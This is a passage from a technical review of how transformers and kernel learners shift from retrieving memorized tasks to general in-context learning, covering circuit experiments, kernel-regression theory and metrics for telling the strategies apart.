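Each intervention mainly harmed one ability. Subtracting random perpendicular directions, equal in number to those in the chosen subspace, did only 2% to 3% damage. Yan and colleagues could also use a linear decoder on the perpendicular subspace to read the statistics that a general predictor needs, such as how often each symbol has occurred. These results are good evidence that one network can contain both strategies and use them on different inputs. The separation disappears in the last layers, where both strategies have to produce the same kind of output.

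The experiment does not show what determines which strategy the network uses. Its design also made the network likely to handle common and rare tasks differently, because each common task appeared far more often than any rare one. Raventós and colleagues made every task equally common in their regression experiments, and a network trained that way may have no natural group of tasks to retrieve.

Networks in this setting seem to shift towards general learning because they get too little data on each rare task, rather than because they run out of capacity to store the tasks. In the main experiment, adding rare tasks left less data for each one. When Yan and colleagues kept the amount per rare task constant, the shift did not occur in the range they could test. Widening the network from 32 to 512 dimensions only delayed the shift.

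### Memorizing some tasks and not others

Even when all tasks are equally common, a network can memorize some of them and not the rest. Gibson and colleagues measured this in their Markov networks with a score for each training chain $k$:

$$\Delta_k=\text{network's loss on chain } k-\text{general predictor's loss on chain } k .$$

If the network beats the general predictor on a particular chain, it has probably stored some knowledge of that chain, but it might also beat it slightly by luck because its predictions have small biases. To allow for this, the team trained three networks on an unlimited supply of chains, which left them nothing to memorize, and scored them on 10,000 fixed chains. The scores typically varied by about 0.001, so the team counted a chain as memorized only if the network's loss was more than 0.001 below the general predictor's.

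The share of memorized chains rose during training and then levelled off. With up to roughly 256 training chains, the network eventually memorized all of them. Beyond that number, the share fell as the number of chains grew. A linear extrapolation suggests that the network would memorize none at about 5,000 chains. Without the 0.001 margin, the share still falls, but at a different rate.

If such a network fully retrieved half of the chains and used pair inference on the other half, its average loss would fall between those of the two ideal predictors and would not describe its behaviour on any single chain. Researchers cannot detect this split from average losses alone, but they can easily compute a score for each task when the general predictor has a known formula.

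The share would decline even if the network had room for exactly 256 chains and always filled it. It would then be 256 divided by the number of chains, which is still 5% at 5,000. If the share instead reached zero, the network would be stopping memorization while it still had room for some chains. However, the zero is an extrapolation, and distinguishing it from 5% would require measurements near 5,000 chains.

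Because the score averages over all positions in a sequence, it shows that a network has an advantage on a chain but not how the network gets that advantage. The network might recognize the chain early and retrieve its solution for the rest of the sequence, or it might combine weak stored knowledge with the frequencies in the context.

### Runs that end in different strategies

Near the boundary between two strategies, the one a network learns can vary between training runs. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on 94 Markov chains, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Some networks developed an induction head early and could predict new chains, others had not done so after 50,000 steps, and hardly any fell in between.

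Almost none of these runs produced a network halfway between retrieval and inference, although their average would suggest one. Kirsch and colleagues saw similar variation between runs near the end of their task identification phase. Results for the middle range that combine several seeds are therefore hard to interpret.

Gibson and colleagues explain the split with a simple model in which the network's output is itself a weighted average. Suppose one circuit gives the correct next state a probability of $\pi_a$ and another gives it $\pi_b$. The network's prediction is

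$$\pi=\vartheta\,\pi_a+(1-\vartheta)\,\pi_b .$$

Training lowers the loss $-\log\pi$, whose gradient changes the weight $\vartheta$ in proportion to $\pi_a-\pi_b$. The weight therefore moves towards whichever circuit currently predicts better. The weights $\vartheta$ and $1-\vartheta$ also multiply the gradients that train the two circuits. When $\vartheta$ reaches 0.9, the first circuit's gradient is multiplied by 0.9 and the second's by 0.1, so the leading circuit also improves faster. A small early lead can grow until one circuit has nearly all the weight, even if the other would have been better in the end.

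If the two circuits are in a race, changing the speed of either should move the boundary, and two experiments found that it did. In the first, the team slowed the part of the first layer that learns to attend to the previous state, which an induction head needs, by a factor of ten. This roughly doubled the number of chains required for inference to prevail over memorization. In the second, they made memorization easier by giving the network the identity of the chain each sequence came from, and the required number rose about tenfold.

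Variation between runs cannot explain every intermediate result, though. Park and colleagues fitted the algorithms' weights separately for each network, and in some networks more than one algorithm had substantial weight. The dominant algorithm also may not stay dominant, since these weights can shift again later in a single network's training.

### Stored labels that depend on the context

In all the cases so far, a network divides its work between two complete strategies, retrieval and general learning. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found a single strategy that combines elements of both.

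They trained a two-layer transformer, with attention but no feedforward blocks, on pictures of handwritten characters. The pictures came from 12,800 classes of character, with 20 pictures per class, and every class had its own fixed label. Each training sequence contained two labeled pictures and then a third, the query, whose label the network had to predict. One of the first two pictures always belonged to the same class as the query. The network could therefore solve the task by remembering the label of every class, or by finding the matching picture in the context and copying its label.

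Since both methods give the same answer on training sequences, Singh and colleagues designed four tests that separate them.

| Test | What the context contains | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels | A matching picture, with 0 and 1 as the labels | Copying from the matching picture | Success early in training, which later faded |
| Label absent | Neither the query's class nor its label | Recalling a label from the weights alone | 0.08% correct at the end (chance is 0.008%) |
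| Label misplaced | The correct label, next to a picture of another class | Using stored knowledge when the label is available | 98.7% correct at the end (chance is 50%) |
| Labels swapped | A matching picture, with the two labels exchanged | Which answer wins: 1 for copying, 0 for the stored label | High early in training, 0 at the end |

Suppose the network learned in training that a certain character has the label 24. By the end of training, it answers 24 for that character if the label appears anywhere in the context, even beside a different character. If 24 does not appear, it almost never gives the right answer. Singh and colleagues call this strategy context-constrained in-weights learning. The link between character and label is in the weights, but the network can use it only to choose among the labels in its input.

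The simplest kind of mixture, a weighted average of pure recall and copying, cannot produce this pattern. When the labels were swapped, the network predicted the stored label, so recall would need more than half of the weight. With that weight, the network would also predict the stored label when that label was absent from the context, but its accuracy on that test was barely above chance.

The attention heads in the second layer explain the result. They attend from the query picture to the label its class had in training, wherever that label is in the context, and copy it to the output. They cannot copy a label that is not in the context. To confirm this, Singh and colleagues kept one head active at a time and set by hand how much it attended to each of the two labels. The network's answer followed the attention almost exactly.

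The network shows a small amount of pure recall. With all attention heads switched off, so that no information from the context could reach the output, it still ranked the correct label above a random one in 62% of cases. But disabling the remaining direct path to the output while keeping the heads on lowered accuracy on the test with a misplaced label by only two percentage points.

### A circuit that both strategies use

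Between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network could both copy from a matching picture and use labels it had stored. During this period, the two strategies shared the second layer rather than having separate circuits.

In-context learning here uses an induction head. A head in the first layer copies information about each picture to the position of the label that follows it. The second layer then attends to a label position where this information matches the query, and copies that label.

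In the hybrid strategy, the first-layer heads attend to the label itself instead of the picture before it. Singh and colleagues think these heads convert each label into a typical representation of its class, although they could not verify this directly. If so, the second layer can do the same job in both strategies, which is to compare the query with the information attached to each label. That information is the class representation in the hybrid strategy and the preceding picture in the other.

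They tested this by swapping weights between stages of the same training run. Putting the final second layer into earlier versions of the network hardly changed their behaviour, except at the very start of training. When they held the first layer fixed at some point and let the rest develop as before, the behaviour stayed as it was at that point. So the change from one strategy to the other happens in the first layer.

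Because the two strategies share a layer, one can help the other develop. Singh and colleagues trained a network on sequences with randomly reassigned labels, a task that only in-context learning can solve. The network learned very slowly from scratch. It learned quickly when they started it with the second layer of a fully trained network that used the hybrid strategy.

That second layer might have been useful only because its original network had once learned in context. The team therefore repeated the experiment with second layers from a network trained on data that in-context learning cannot solve. Layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences still helped. Earlier ones were not developed enough, and later ones had apparently become too specialized. Once the hybrid strategy had fully formed, in-context learning did not appear even when the team switched the network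 to ordinary training sequences.

Singh and colleagues call this combination of cooperation and competition "coopetition". They reproduce it with a small model that learns four vectors by minimizing

$$\bigl(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\mu\bigr)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2 .$$

The starred vectors are the targets. The vector $a$ stands for the first-layer part of in-context learning, $d$ for the first-layer part of the hybrid strategy, and $b$ and $c$ for the second layer that both strategies share. Each strategy is a product of three vectors, so it works only when all three match their targets. The constant $\mu$ gives in-context learning a small disadvantage, and the last term penalizes having both $a$ and $d$. The hybrid strategy is slower to learn because $d$ has 160 components,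 while the other vectors have 20 each.

In simulations, the model first learns $a$, $b$ and $c$. As $d$ catches up, the penalty drives $a$ back to zero, and in-context learning disappears. Since the team built sharing, competition and different speeds into the model, this outcome shows only that these ingredients are sufficient. A more telling result, which the team did not deliberately build in, is that the hybrid strategy gets slightly worse for a short time while in-context learning forms. They then found a similar brief worsening in the loss curves of the real transformer.

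It is less clear how widely the hybrid strategy occurs. The correct label was always one of two in the context, so training favored a strategy that only chooses between those two. In-context learning also appeared in these small networks with only one of the three position encodings the team tried. The stored knowledge concerns single items, whereas a regression network has to retrieve a rule that covers a whole sequence.

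An intervention like that of Yan and colleagues can separate two strategies that use different directions in the hidden states. But if the strategies share a layer, as they do here, damaging that layer would harm both, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network has only one.

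## The view that one estimator explains the middle range without separate strategies

A network could also pass from retrieval to general learning while following one learning rule throughout, without separate strategies. On this view, the results look like memorizing when the training tasks are few or unevenly spread, and like general learning when they are many and evenly spread.

Linear attention is the simplest example, because only its learned matrix depends on the training tasks. When there are fewer tasks than dimensions, the tasks don't span every direction, and the layer misses the directions outside their span. The layer's procedure stays the same as tasks are added, but Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?*, describe a sharp change from memorizing to generalizing when the number of tasks reaches the number of dimensions,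 given long contexts and plentiful data.

Turnbull and Simon point out that linear attention cannot represent the retrieval predictor, so unlike transformers, it never settles on one seen task. Their November 2026 study uses a learning rule that can represent both ends of the range.

### Learning with fixed features

That rule is kernel regression, which predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs:

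$$\hat f(z)=\sum_i a_i\,K(z,z_i).$$

The kernel $K$ measures similarity between inputs, and training sets the weights $a_i$. Each input $z$ is a whole context, with all its example pairs and the query.

Kernel regression is equivalent to linear regression on a long list of features, which are quantities computed from the input. The kernel fixes this list in advance, and training only sets the weight of each feature. Neural networks usually change their features during training, which is called feature learning. A network has to do this to build an induction head, for example, so kernel regression cannot build one.

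Turnbull and Simon studied kernels that treat all directions of the input alike. These kernels learn low-degree polynomials from few training sequences and need many more for higher degrees. With unlimited data, they reach the function with the lowest training loss, which is the retrieval predictor, but with less data they learn only its simplest parts.

### The general solution as a simpler version of retrieval

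The earlier example with seen tasks at −1 and +1 shows what those parts look like. Let $s=\sum_j x_jy_j$. With a noise variance of 0.25, the retrieval estimate simplifies to

$$\hat w_{\text{ret}}=\tanh(4s),$$

an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and +1. Now replace the curve with the straight line through zero that fits it best on contexts from the two seen tasks. If every input is 1, the slope of this line after $n$ examples is $1/(n+0.25)$. For the held-out task at 0.4, where $s=0.4n$, the line gives $0.4n/(n+0.25)$, which is exactly the ridge estimate. The line comes from two seen tasks only, yet it works on a task between them. The bend in the curve is what pulls the retrieval estimate to +1.

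In more dimensions, the retrieval predictor splits into similar parts. The first, of degree one, applies the average seen task $\hat\mu$ to the query. The next important part has degree three, because it multiplies a target, an example input and the query. For $L$ examples in $d$ dimensions, with input variance $1/d$ per coordinate, evenly spread tasks and little noise, the two parts together give the estimate

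$$\hat w_3\approx\hat\mu+\frac{d}{L+d+1}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{L}y_ix_i-\frac{L}{d}\hat\mu\Bigr).$$

With $L$ examples in $d$ dimensions, the degree-three function moves the estimate, on average, a fraction $L/(L+d+1)$ of the way from the average seen task to the true task, whether or not the true task is in the training set. This fraction approaches 1 slowly as $L$ grows and is only 63% with 15 examples in 8 dimensions, so the function only approximates ridge regression unless contexts are long. Parts of degree five and above pull the estimate towards individual seen tasks.

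Turnbull and Simon also prove an exact relation between the two ideal predictors. Replacing the list of seen tasks in the retrieval formula with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance gives ridge regression with that mean and covariance. Retrieval therefore differs from this ridge regression only because of higher-order statistics of the seen tasks, such as their skewness (lopsidedness) and kurtosis (the weight of their tails compared with a normal distribution). Unlike blurring the seen tasks, this replacement fills the gaps between them without widening the prior.

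The higher-order statistics shrink as the number of tasks grows. For tasks drawn from a normal distribution, their typical size falls as one over the square root of the number of tasks, so it is about 23 times smaller at 32,768 tasks than at 64. The covariance also becomes more even. A learner that has learned only the low-degree parts therefore gets closer to ridge regression and has less to gain from learning the rest.

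On this view, a network can succeed on held-out tasks, even though retrieval would give a lower training loss, because it has not finished fitting the retrieval predictor. The argument relies on an approximate description of the order in which kernels learn. Turnbull and Simon have not proved this description in general, but the learning curves it predicts closely matched those in their kernel experiments.

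### Reproducing the task-diversity curves

Turnbull and Simon varied the number of tasks using a random features network, a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. It approximates kernel regression and takes less compute to train on many sequences. They kept the 8 dimensions and noise variance of the original regression experiment, used 15 examples per context, and trained on between 1 and 1,024 tasks.

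With up to four training tasks, the network's error on held-out tasks followed that of the retrieval predictor. It then moved towards ridge regression's error until about 64 training tasks, where it levelled off a little short of it. The familiar trade-off between accuracy on seen and held-out tasks can therefore arise without attention or feature learning.

The match with transformers is only partial. At 64 tasks, the transformer in the experiment of Raventós and colleagues still followed the retrieval predictor, while the random features network was already close to its best on held-out tasks. Turnbull and Simon stopped training once their network came close to the best degree-three solution, because learning the next terms would have taken at least 100 times as many sequences. Their curves therefore show how a low-degree function changes with the number of tasks, but not a fixed-feature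 network that fully memorizes a short list of tasks and generalizes from a long one.

Another experiment separates the effect of the number of tasks from that of their arrangement. Turnbull and Simon trained a random features network on four tasks in three dimensions, placed at the corners of a regular tetrahedron so that their mean was zero and their variance was the same in every direction. The network learned to handle new tasks almost perfectly. After nearly a billion sequences it had not begun to memorize the four training tasks, though the theory predicts that it eventually would.

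They then tested whether the arrangement also matters for a transformer, which does learn features. They trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks in 8 dimensions and gave every training set the same mean and covariance.

| Training set of 256 tasks | Behaviour over 300,000 training steps |
|---|---|
| Random draws from a normal distribution | Approaches ridge regression, then memorizes |
| Symmetric, with kurtosis cut to 30% | Approaches ridge regression and stays near it for longer |
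| Symmetric, with almost no kurtosis | Stays near ridge regression throughout |

This is the best evidence that the theory applies to transformers. The last two rows are the cleaner comparison, because the random draws are also skewed. The result counts against the idea that limited storage delays memorization. The symmetric sets pair every vector with its negative, so 128 vectors determine all 256, and a network short of storage should memorize them sooner. Turnbull and Simon conclude that the tasks' resemblance to a normal distribution matters, not their number. In ordinary experiments, which draw tasks at random, the two increase together.

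Networks without attention also support this view. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, trained multilayer perceptrons, which consist only of feedforward layers, on a fixed list of regression vectors in 8 dimensions. They also trained MLP-Mixers, which alternate feedforward layers across positions and across features. As the list grew, the error of both architectures moved from that of the retrieval predictor to that of ridge regression, on both seen and new tasks. Transformers made this change with somewhat fewer tasks.

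The plain perceptrons failed with more than 26 examples in the context, while the Mixers stayed close to optimal with much longer contexts. Architecture therefore affects how well a network learns in context, even if the crossover is common to all three architectures. Tong and Pehlevan's results show that the crossover does not require attention. But their networks could change their features during training, and the results do not establish whether each network used one procedure or two.

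### When the target is nonlinear

In linear regression, one low-degree function comes close to the general solution. Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, studied a harder case in October 2026. A single-index target depends on the input through only one direction, which is the task:

$$y=g\left(\frac{w^\top x}{\sqrt d}\right)+\varepsilon .$$

The direction $w$ changes between tasks, while the nonlinear function $g$ stays the same. In the experiments, $g$ has a linear and a quadratic part.

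Linear attention alone can use only the linear part. Letey and colleagues show that the nonlinear part acts like extra noise, which more training tasks cannot remove. In Gu and colleagues' function, the quadratic part accounts for a quarter of the variance, so the error of linear attention cannot fall below 0.25, where always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

Gu and colleagues compared two ways to overcome this limit. Their kernel learner turns each input into a fixed list of linear and quadratic features and then applies linear attention. Their feature learner applies linear attention to the original inputs and passes the result through a learned nonlinear function. They trained both on 24 tasks in 32 dimensions, with 1,024 examples per context.

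| Training sequences | Learner | Error on seen tasks | Error on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | Kernel | 0.088 | 0.675 |
| 36,864 | Feature | 0.061 | 0.421 |
| 1,200,000 | Kernel | 0.037 | 0.657 |
| 1,200,000 | Feature | 0.046 | 0.354 |

With enough data, the kernel learner does better than the feature learner on seen tasks but much worse on new ones. The 24 tasks cover a small part of the kernel learner's space of 559 features, whereas the feature learner has only 32 directions to cover.

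The team then varied the number of tasks from 24 to 192 in 24 dimensions. With more tasks, the performance gap between seen and held-out tasks narrowed for both learners. The kernel learner improved on held-out tasks but got worse on seen ones, while the feature learner mainly improved on held-out tasks.

Their theory also predicts when the kernel learner loses its advantage on seen tasks. With unlimited training sequences and long contexts, the errors on seen tasks are approximately

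$$\text{kernel: }\frac{\kappa}{\alpha},\qquad \text{feature: }\frac{5\min(1,\kappa)}{3\alpha},$$

where $\kappa$ is the number of tasks per dimension and $\alpha$ the number of examples per dimension. The feature learner's error stops growing once there are as many tasks as dimensions. The kernel learner's error keeps growing and overtakes it at $\kappa=5/3$, or 40 tasks in 24 dimensions. In the experiments, the order of the two learners did reverse between 24 and 48 tasks. This crossover concerns which learner is more accurate on seen tasks, and neither of them changes strategy there.

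The feature learner shows how one formula can cover the whole range. With unlimited training sequences, its attention matrix is

$$W=S\,(S+\tau I)^{-1},$$

where $S$ is the average of $ww^\top$ over the seen tasks and $\tau$ shrinks as contexts get longer. Like linear attention on linear targets, it ignores directions that no seen task includes. As tasks accumulate, $S$ approaches the identity matrix and the learner treats all directions alike.

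This supports the claim that the gap between seen and held-out tasks can shrink without the network switching strategies. It gives weaker support to a single account of retrieval and general learning, because both learners use linear attention and neither can use the exponential weights of the retrieval predictor. It also shows that feature learning can greatly affect how well a network generalizes from few tasks, even where general learning is possible without it.

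### The objection from circuits

Gibson and colleagues found different circuits for retrieval and general learning in transformers trained on Markov chains, and they could move the boundary between the two by slowing one of the circuits. This seems to contradict the idea of a single estimator.

One reply is that different mechanisms can produce similar outputs. A random features network has no induction head, yet its errors change with the number of tasks in much the same way as a transformer's, so those error curves cannot show that a transformer contains two circuits. Gibson and colleagues' own simplified model, which has a single route from context to prediction, also passes from retrieval to general learning. For the same reason, however, a kernel that reproduces a transformer's error curve does not show that the transformer works like a kernel. This argument does not weaken evidence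 from intervening in a transformer's circuits.

Some of that evidence is hard to explain with one smooth estimator. Kernel regression with a small penalty on its weights has exactly one solution for a given training set, so the random seed makes no difference. But Gibson and colleagues' networks near the boundary split into two groups when only the seed changed.

The induction head also forms abruptly. Gibson and colleagues explain this with a reduced transformer in which two quantities matter: how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and how strongly the second layer uses that information to find matches. Weak regularities in the data make both grow slowly, with little effect on the loss until both are large enough, when the loss drops sharply. This joint growth cannot happen if the features are fixed.

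These findings come from Markov chains, while the kernel theory covers linear regression with normally distributed inputs, where Raventós and colleagues saw a smooth crossover. Both accounts could be right in their own setting. Even in regression, however, the kernel theory does not predict the number of tasks at which transformers stop retrieving. It implies that both the number and the spread of the tasks should matter, but it does not derive the threshold near 120° that Goddard and colleagues found. Yan and colleagues also disabled learning on new tasks while barely affecting common ones, which is unexpected if retrieval consists of the general solution plus corrections.

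Wurgaft and colleagues also describe a smooth passage between the two ideal predictors, but they treat the middle range as a weighted average of both. If the network gives retrieval a weight of $p$, every higher-degree part that separates retrieval from the general predictor should appear at the same fraction $p$ of its full strength. In the kernel theory, the parts of degree five should instead appear well before those of degree seven. Turnbull and Simon tracked such parts in a random features network and found that the lower-degree ones came first. The same measurement on a transformer between the two regimes would help determine whether it averages two solutions or has a single solution that is still incomplete.

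## Can outputs on held-out tasks tell the strategies apart?

As the number of training tasks grows, transformers, fixed-feature networks and networks without attention can all move from the retrieval predictor's error towards that of ridge regression, so an error curve alone does not identify a strategy. Outputs can still rule strategies out, but how many depends on the choice of test tasks and measurements.

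### What each strategy should look like

The table below shows how a network would behave if it carried out each strategy exactly. "Held-out" means new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. "Outside" means tasks that this distribution does not cover, such as regression vectors beyond the edge of a training cap. "Blending" refers to the version with stored regions, because blending under uncertainty is part of retrieval.

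| Strategy | Improvement with context | Loss on seen tasks | Loss on held-out tasks | Loss outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memorization | None | Low from the start, if the input reveals the task | High | High |
| Retrieval | Fast on seen tasks; little or none on others | Lowest possible | High, even with long contexts | High |
| Blending | Fast on seen tasks, slower on others | Slightly above retrieval | Intermediate, falling with context | High at first, falling slowly |
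| Confined learning | On all tasks in the training region | Low | Low | High, even with long contexts |
| Mixture with fixed weights | On all tasks, but incomplete on new ones | Between the two ideal predictors | Intermediate, levelling off above the general predictor | Same pattern as for held-out tasks |
| Mixture with weights that follow the context | On all tasks | Close to retrieval | Close to the general predictor once the context shows the task is new | Same pattern as for held-out tasks |
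| General learning | On all tasks | Above retrieval early in a sequence, similar later | Lowest possible | Falls with context, within the same family of functions |

Outputs on tasks seen in training reveal very little about which strategy a network uses, because every strategy except fixed memorization improves with context on these tasks and reaches a low loss. Held-out tasks can reveal retrieval, but they can't distinguish confined from general learning, because those two differ only outside the training distribution. Even there, a failure counts as confinement only if the general predictor would have succeeded. For example, a network that fails on quadratic functions may still have learned ridge regression perfectly, since ridge regression would fail on them too.

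The difference between seen and held-out loss is a poor substitute for the two losses. As the number of tasks grew, this difference shrank for both of Gu and colleagues' learners, but for one of them it shrank partly because the loss on seen tasks rose.

Blending and the two mixtures are the hardest to tell apart because all three can produce an intermediate loss on held-out tasks. Separating them requires examining the predictions themselves.

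### The part of the loss that no network can avoid

A high loss after a few examples need not mean a poor strategy, because the examples may leave the task uncertain. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, separate the two sources of error. Let $f$ be the true value at the query, without noise, and $h$ the network's prediction. Then

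$$\mathbb E\left[(h-f)^2\right]=\underbrace{\mathbb E\left[(h-h_{\text{Bayes}})^2\right]}_{\text{Bayes gap}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\left[\mathrm{Var}(f\mid\text{context})\right]}_{\text{posterior variance}} .$$

The Bayes gap measures how far the network is from the best possible predictor, and better training can shrink it. Even the best predictor has some remaining uncertainty, called the posterior variance, which only more examples can reduce. In the one-dimensional example with noise variance 0.25 and every input equal to 1, the posterior variance under the general prior is $0.25/(n+0.25)$ after $n$ examples, which is 0.20 after one example and 0.06 after four. A network with an average squared error of 0.20 on held-out tasks after one example is therefore doing as well as possible.

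This is the same kind of identity that explains why training favours retrieval, and it applies separately to each set of test tasks. The best predictor is retrieval on seen tasks and the general predictor on held-out ones. On each set, the network's loss exceeds the best predictor's by the network's mean squared distance from that predictor. An experimenter can therefore get these two distances from ordinary loss curves, but has to compare predictions directly to get the network's distance from retrieval on held-out tasks or from the general predictor on seen ones.

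Wakayama and Suzuki also show that the gap depends on the amount of training data. They prove a bound for a simplified transformer that attends equally to all examples, with terms that shrink as the number of training sequences $N$ and their length $p$ increase. They also measure the gap in a standard transformer trained on a mixture of linear and nonlinear functions. A curve that combines $pN$ and $N$ explains 91% of the variation in the gap, while a curve in $N$ alone explains 3% and a curve in $p$ alone explains 2%. A gap on held-out tasks may therefore reflect too little training data rather than an intermediate strategy.

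Wakayama and Suzuki also prove that when training covers several families of functions and each example favours the correct family on average, uncertainty about the family falls exponentially with the number of examples. The remaining error comes from estimating the function within that family. They conclude that tests with few examples mainly measure whether a network can identify the family, while tests with more examples measure learning within it. Their theory does not address retrieval of individual tasks, since every training sequence uses a newly drawn function.

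### Relative distance

To compare predictions directly, write $M$ for the retrieval predictor's output, $G$ for the general predictor's and $h$ for the network's. Let $d$ be a measure of the difference between two sets of predictions, averaged over test prompts. For regression it can be the mean squared difference, and for probabilities it can be the average of the KL divergences in both directions. Wurgaft and colleagues combine three such distances in one score:

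$$r=\frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)},\qquad \text{relative distance}=\frac{r+1}{2}.$$

The score is 0 if the network matches the general predictor and 1 if it matches retrieval. Wurgaft and colleagues plotted it for many combinations of numbers of tasks and training times, and found two clear regimes with a boundary between them.

If $d$ is the mean squared difference, the score simplifies to

$$\frac{r+1}{2}=\frac{\mathbb E\left[(h-G)(M-G)\right]}{\mathbb E\left[(M-G)^2\right]} .$$

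This is the weight on retrieval in the weighted average of $M$ and $G$ that best fits the network. The formula gives this weight even when the fit is poor. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that using the score means assuming the network lies on a line between the two predictors.

A score of 0.5 can therefore come from different kinds of networks. Suppose $M$ and $G$ differ by $\delta$ on every prompt. A network that always predicts halfway between them has a squared error of $0.25\delta^2$ against both. A network that uses $M$ on a random half of the prompts and $G$ on the other half has a squared error of zero on one half and $\delta^2$ on the other against each predictor, which averages to $0.5\delta^2$. A network could also use a third procedure that is equally far from $M$ and $G$.

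| Network | Squared distance from M | Squared distance from G | Relative distance | Error left after the best weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even average on every prompt | 0.25δ² | 0.25δ² | 0.5 | 0 |
| Switches on half the prompts | 0.5δ² | 0.5δ² | 0.5 | 0.25δ² |
| Third procedure | δ² | δ² | 0.5 | 0.75δ² |

The last column equals $d(h,G)-p^2d(G,M)$, where $p$ is the relative distance. Reporting either this quantity or the absolute distances distinguishes the three networks in the table. Wurgaft and colleagues report absolute distances alongside their maps.

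Absolute averages are not always enough either, because a third procedure could have an average squared distance of $0.5\delta^2$ from both predictors, just like the network that switches. The experimenter then has to compute the position $(h-G)/(M-G)$ separately for each prompt. A network that switches has a position of 0 or 1 on each prompt, while an even average always has 0.5. In regression, a single query gives an unreliable position when $M$ and $G$ agree on it, so it is better to send many queries with the same context, recover the regression vector that the network's answers imply, and compare that vector with the two ideal estimates.

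### How the position changes with context

Tracking a network's position along a sequence can also help tell the strategies apart. In the one-dimensional example, the seen tasks are −1 and +1, the held-out task is 0.4, and every example has $x=1$ and $y=0.4$. The table shows the positions of three strategies on the scale from the general predictor (0) to retrieval (1). All three start between these endpoints.

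| Examples so far | Average with fixed weights | Mixture with updated weights | Stored regions, variance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.50 | below 0.001 | 0.12 |

Stored regions are almost indistinguishable from an even average after two examples, but clearly different after 20. The fixed average never gets closer to the general predictor, while the other two strategies approach it at different speeds. In the mixture with updated weights, each example multiplies the evidence against the seen tasks, so the weight on retrieval eventually falls exponentially. With stored regions, the pull towards the nearest seen task weakens only in proportion to $1/n$ once contexts are long.

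A score averaged over all positions in the sequence would discard this information.

### Test conditions that hide the difference

When there are very many training tasks, the two ideal predictors, $M$ and $G$, nearly agree, so small errors in the network's predictions can dominate the comparison. Suppose these stray errors have a typical size of 0.05. If $M$ and $G$ typically differ by 1, the errors can change the relative distance by at most 0.05. If $M$ and $G$ differ by only 0.1, the same errors can change it by up to 0.5, which is half the scale.

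The same problem can arise early in training. When trained on many Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues' network at first appeared similar to both retrieval and inference from single-state frequencies, because both predictors gave every state nearly the same probability.

An experimenter can reduce this problem by choosing held-out tasks on which the two predictors disagree most, such as regression vectors far from every vector seen in training. But such tasks are unusual under the training distribution, so a network that fails on them may be a confined learner rather than one that retrieves. The experimenter therefore still needs ordinary held-out tasks for comparison.

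Long contexts make differences in the prior hard to detect. On seen tasks, retrieval and ridge regression both converge to the true vector. Two general predictors with different priors also converge. In the example with the task at 0.4, a prior with variance 1 gives an estimate of 0.32 after one example, and a prior with variance 4 gives 0.38. After 20 examples, both give 0.40. Long contexts are useful for telling retrieval from a general predictor on held-out tasks, because retrieval still has an error after the general predictor's has disappeared.

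Results from short contexts can also mislead. Aswadi and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 255 draws from urns and tested them on prompts of 16 draws. As the number of urns increased, the distance between predictions on these prompts did not show the change from retrieval to general learning, although another measurement on the same prompts did. They attribute this to the network staying closer to retrieval early in a sequence. Results from any single context length can mislead, so reports should cover every position.

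Averaging over tasks can also hide differences between them. Wurgaft and colleagues tested networks on 500 sequences, one from each of 500 held-out tasks. This gives a broad average, but one sequence per task isn't enough to tell a difficult task from an unlucky set of examples. Several sequences per task would show whether a network handles some tasks well and others badly, as Gibson and colleagues' chain-by-chain scores did for training chains.

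Averaging over seen and held-out tasks together can also hide a strategy. Gibson and colleagues' similarity measure gives equal weight to sequences from seen and new chains. A network that retrieved on seen chains and inferred on new ones would exactly match a different ideal predictor on each half, but its combined score would place it partway between the two. Gibson and colleagues also plot the two losses separately, so they don't depend on this measure alone.

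### Undertraining can look like a strategy

A network that has barely begun to learn can get the same score as a perfect general learner. Early in training on linear regression, networks often predict zero whatever the context. In the example above, after four examples, retrieval predicts 1.00, ridge predicts 0.38 and such a network predicts 0. Ridge's prediction lies between the other two, so the network's relative distance, computed with squared differences, is −0.60. Wurgaft and colleagues set values below 0 to 0, which is also the score for an exact match with the general predictor.

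They deal with this by excluding the earliest part of training. For each network, they find the best weighted average of the two ideal predictors and measure how far the network's predictions are from it. They apply their theory only once this error is close to its minimum. The cut-off is 10% of the way from the minimum to the maximum in regression and 20% in their other settings. Because the cut-off is relative to the smallest error observed, it excludes early training but does not guarantee that the remaining error is small, so the absolute size of that error needs a separate check.

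Undertraining can also matter much later. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) analyses a model in which every document comes from one of $D$ topics. One ideal predictor uses knowledge of the topics, while the other ignores them and adds one to each count from the context. These correspond to the retrieval and general predictors. Transformers need an amount of training data roughly proportional to $D$ to learn the topics, whereas a method that reconstructs the topics from simple statistics needs a number of samples that grows with $D^2$.

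An experimenter who adds tasks without adding training data may therefore mistake a shortage of data per task, like the one in Yan and colleagues' experiments, for an effect of task diversity. Keeping the data per task constant and testing the network at several points in training would help separate the two.

### Recovering the implied prior and posterior

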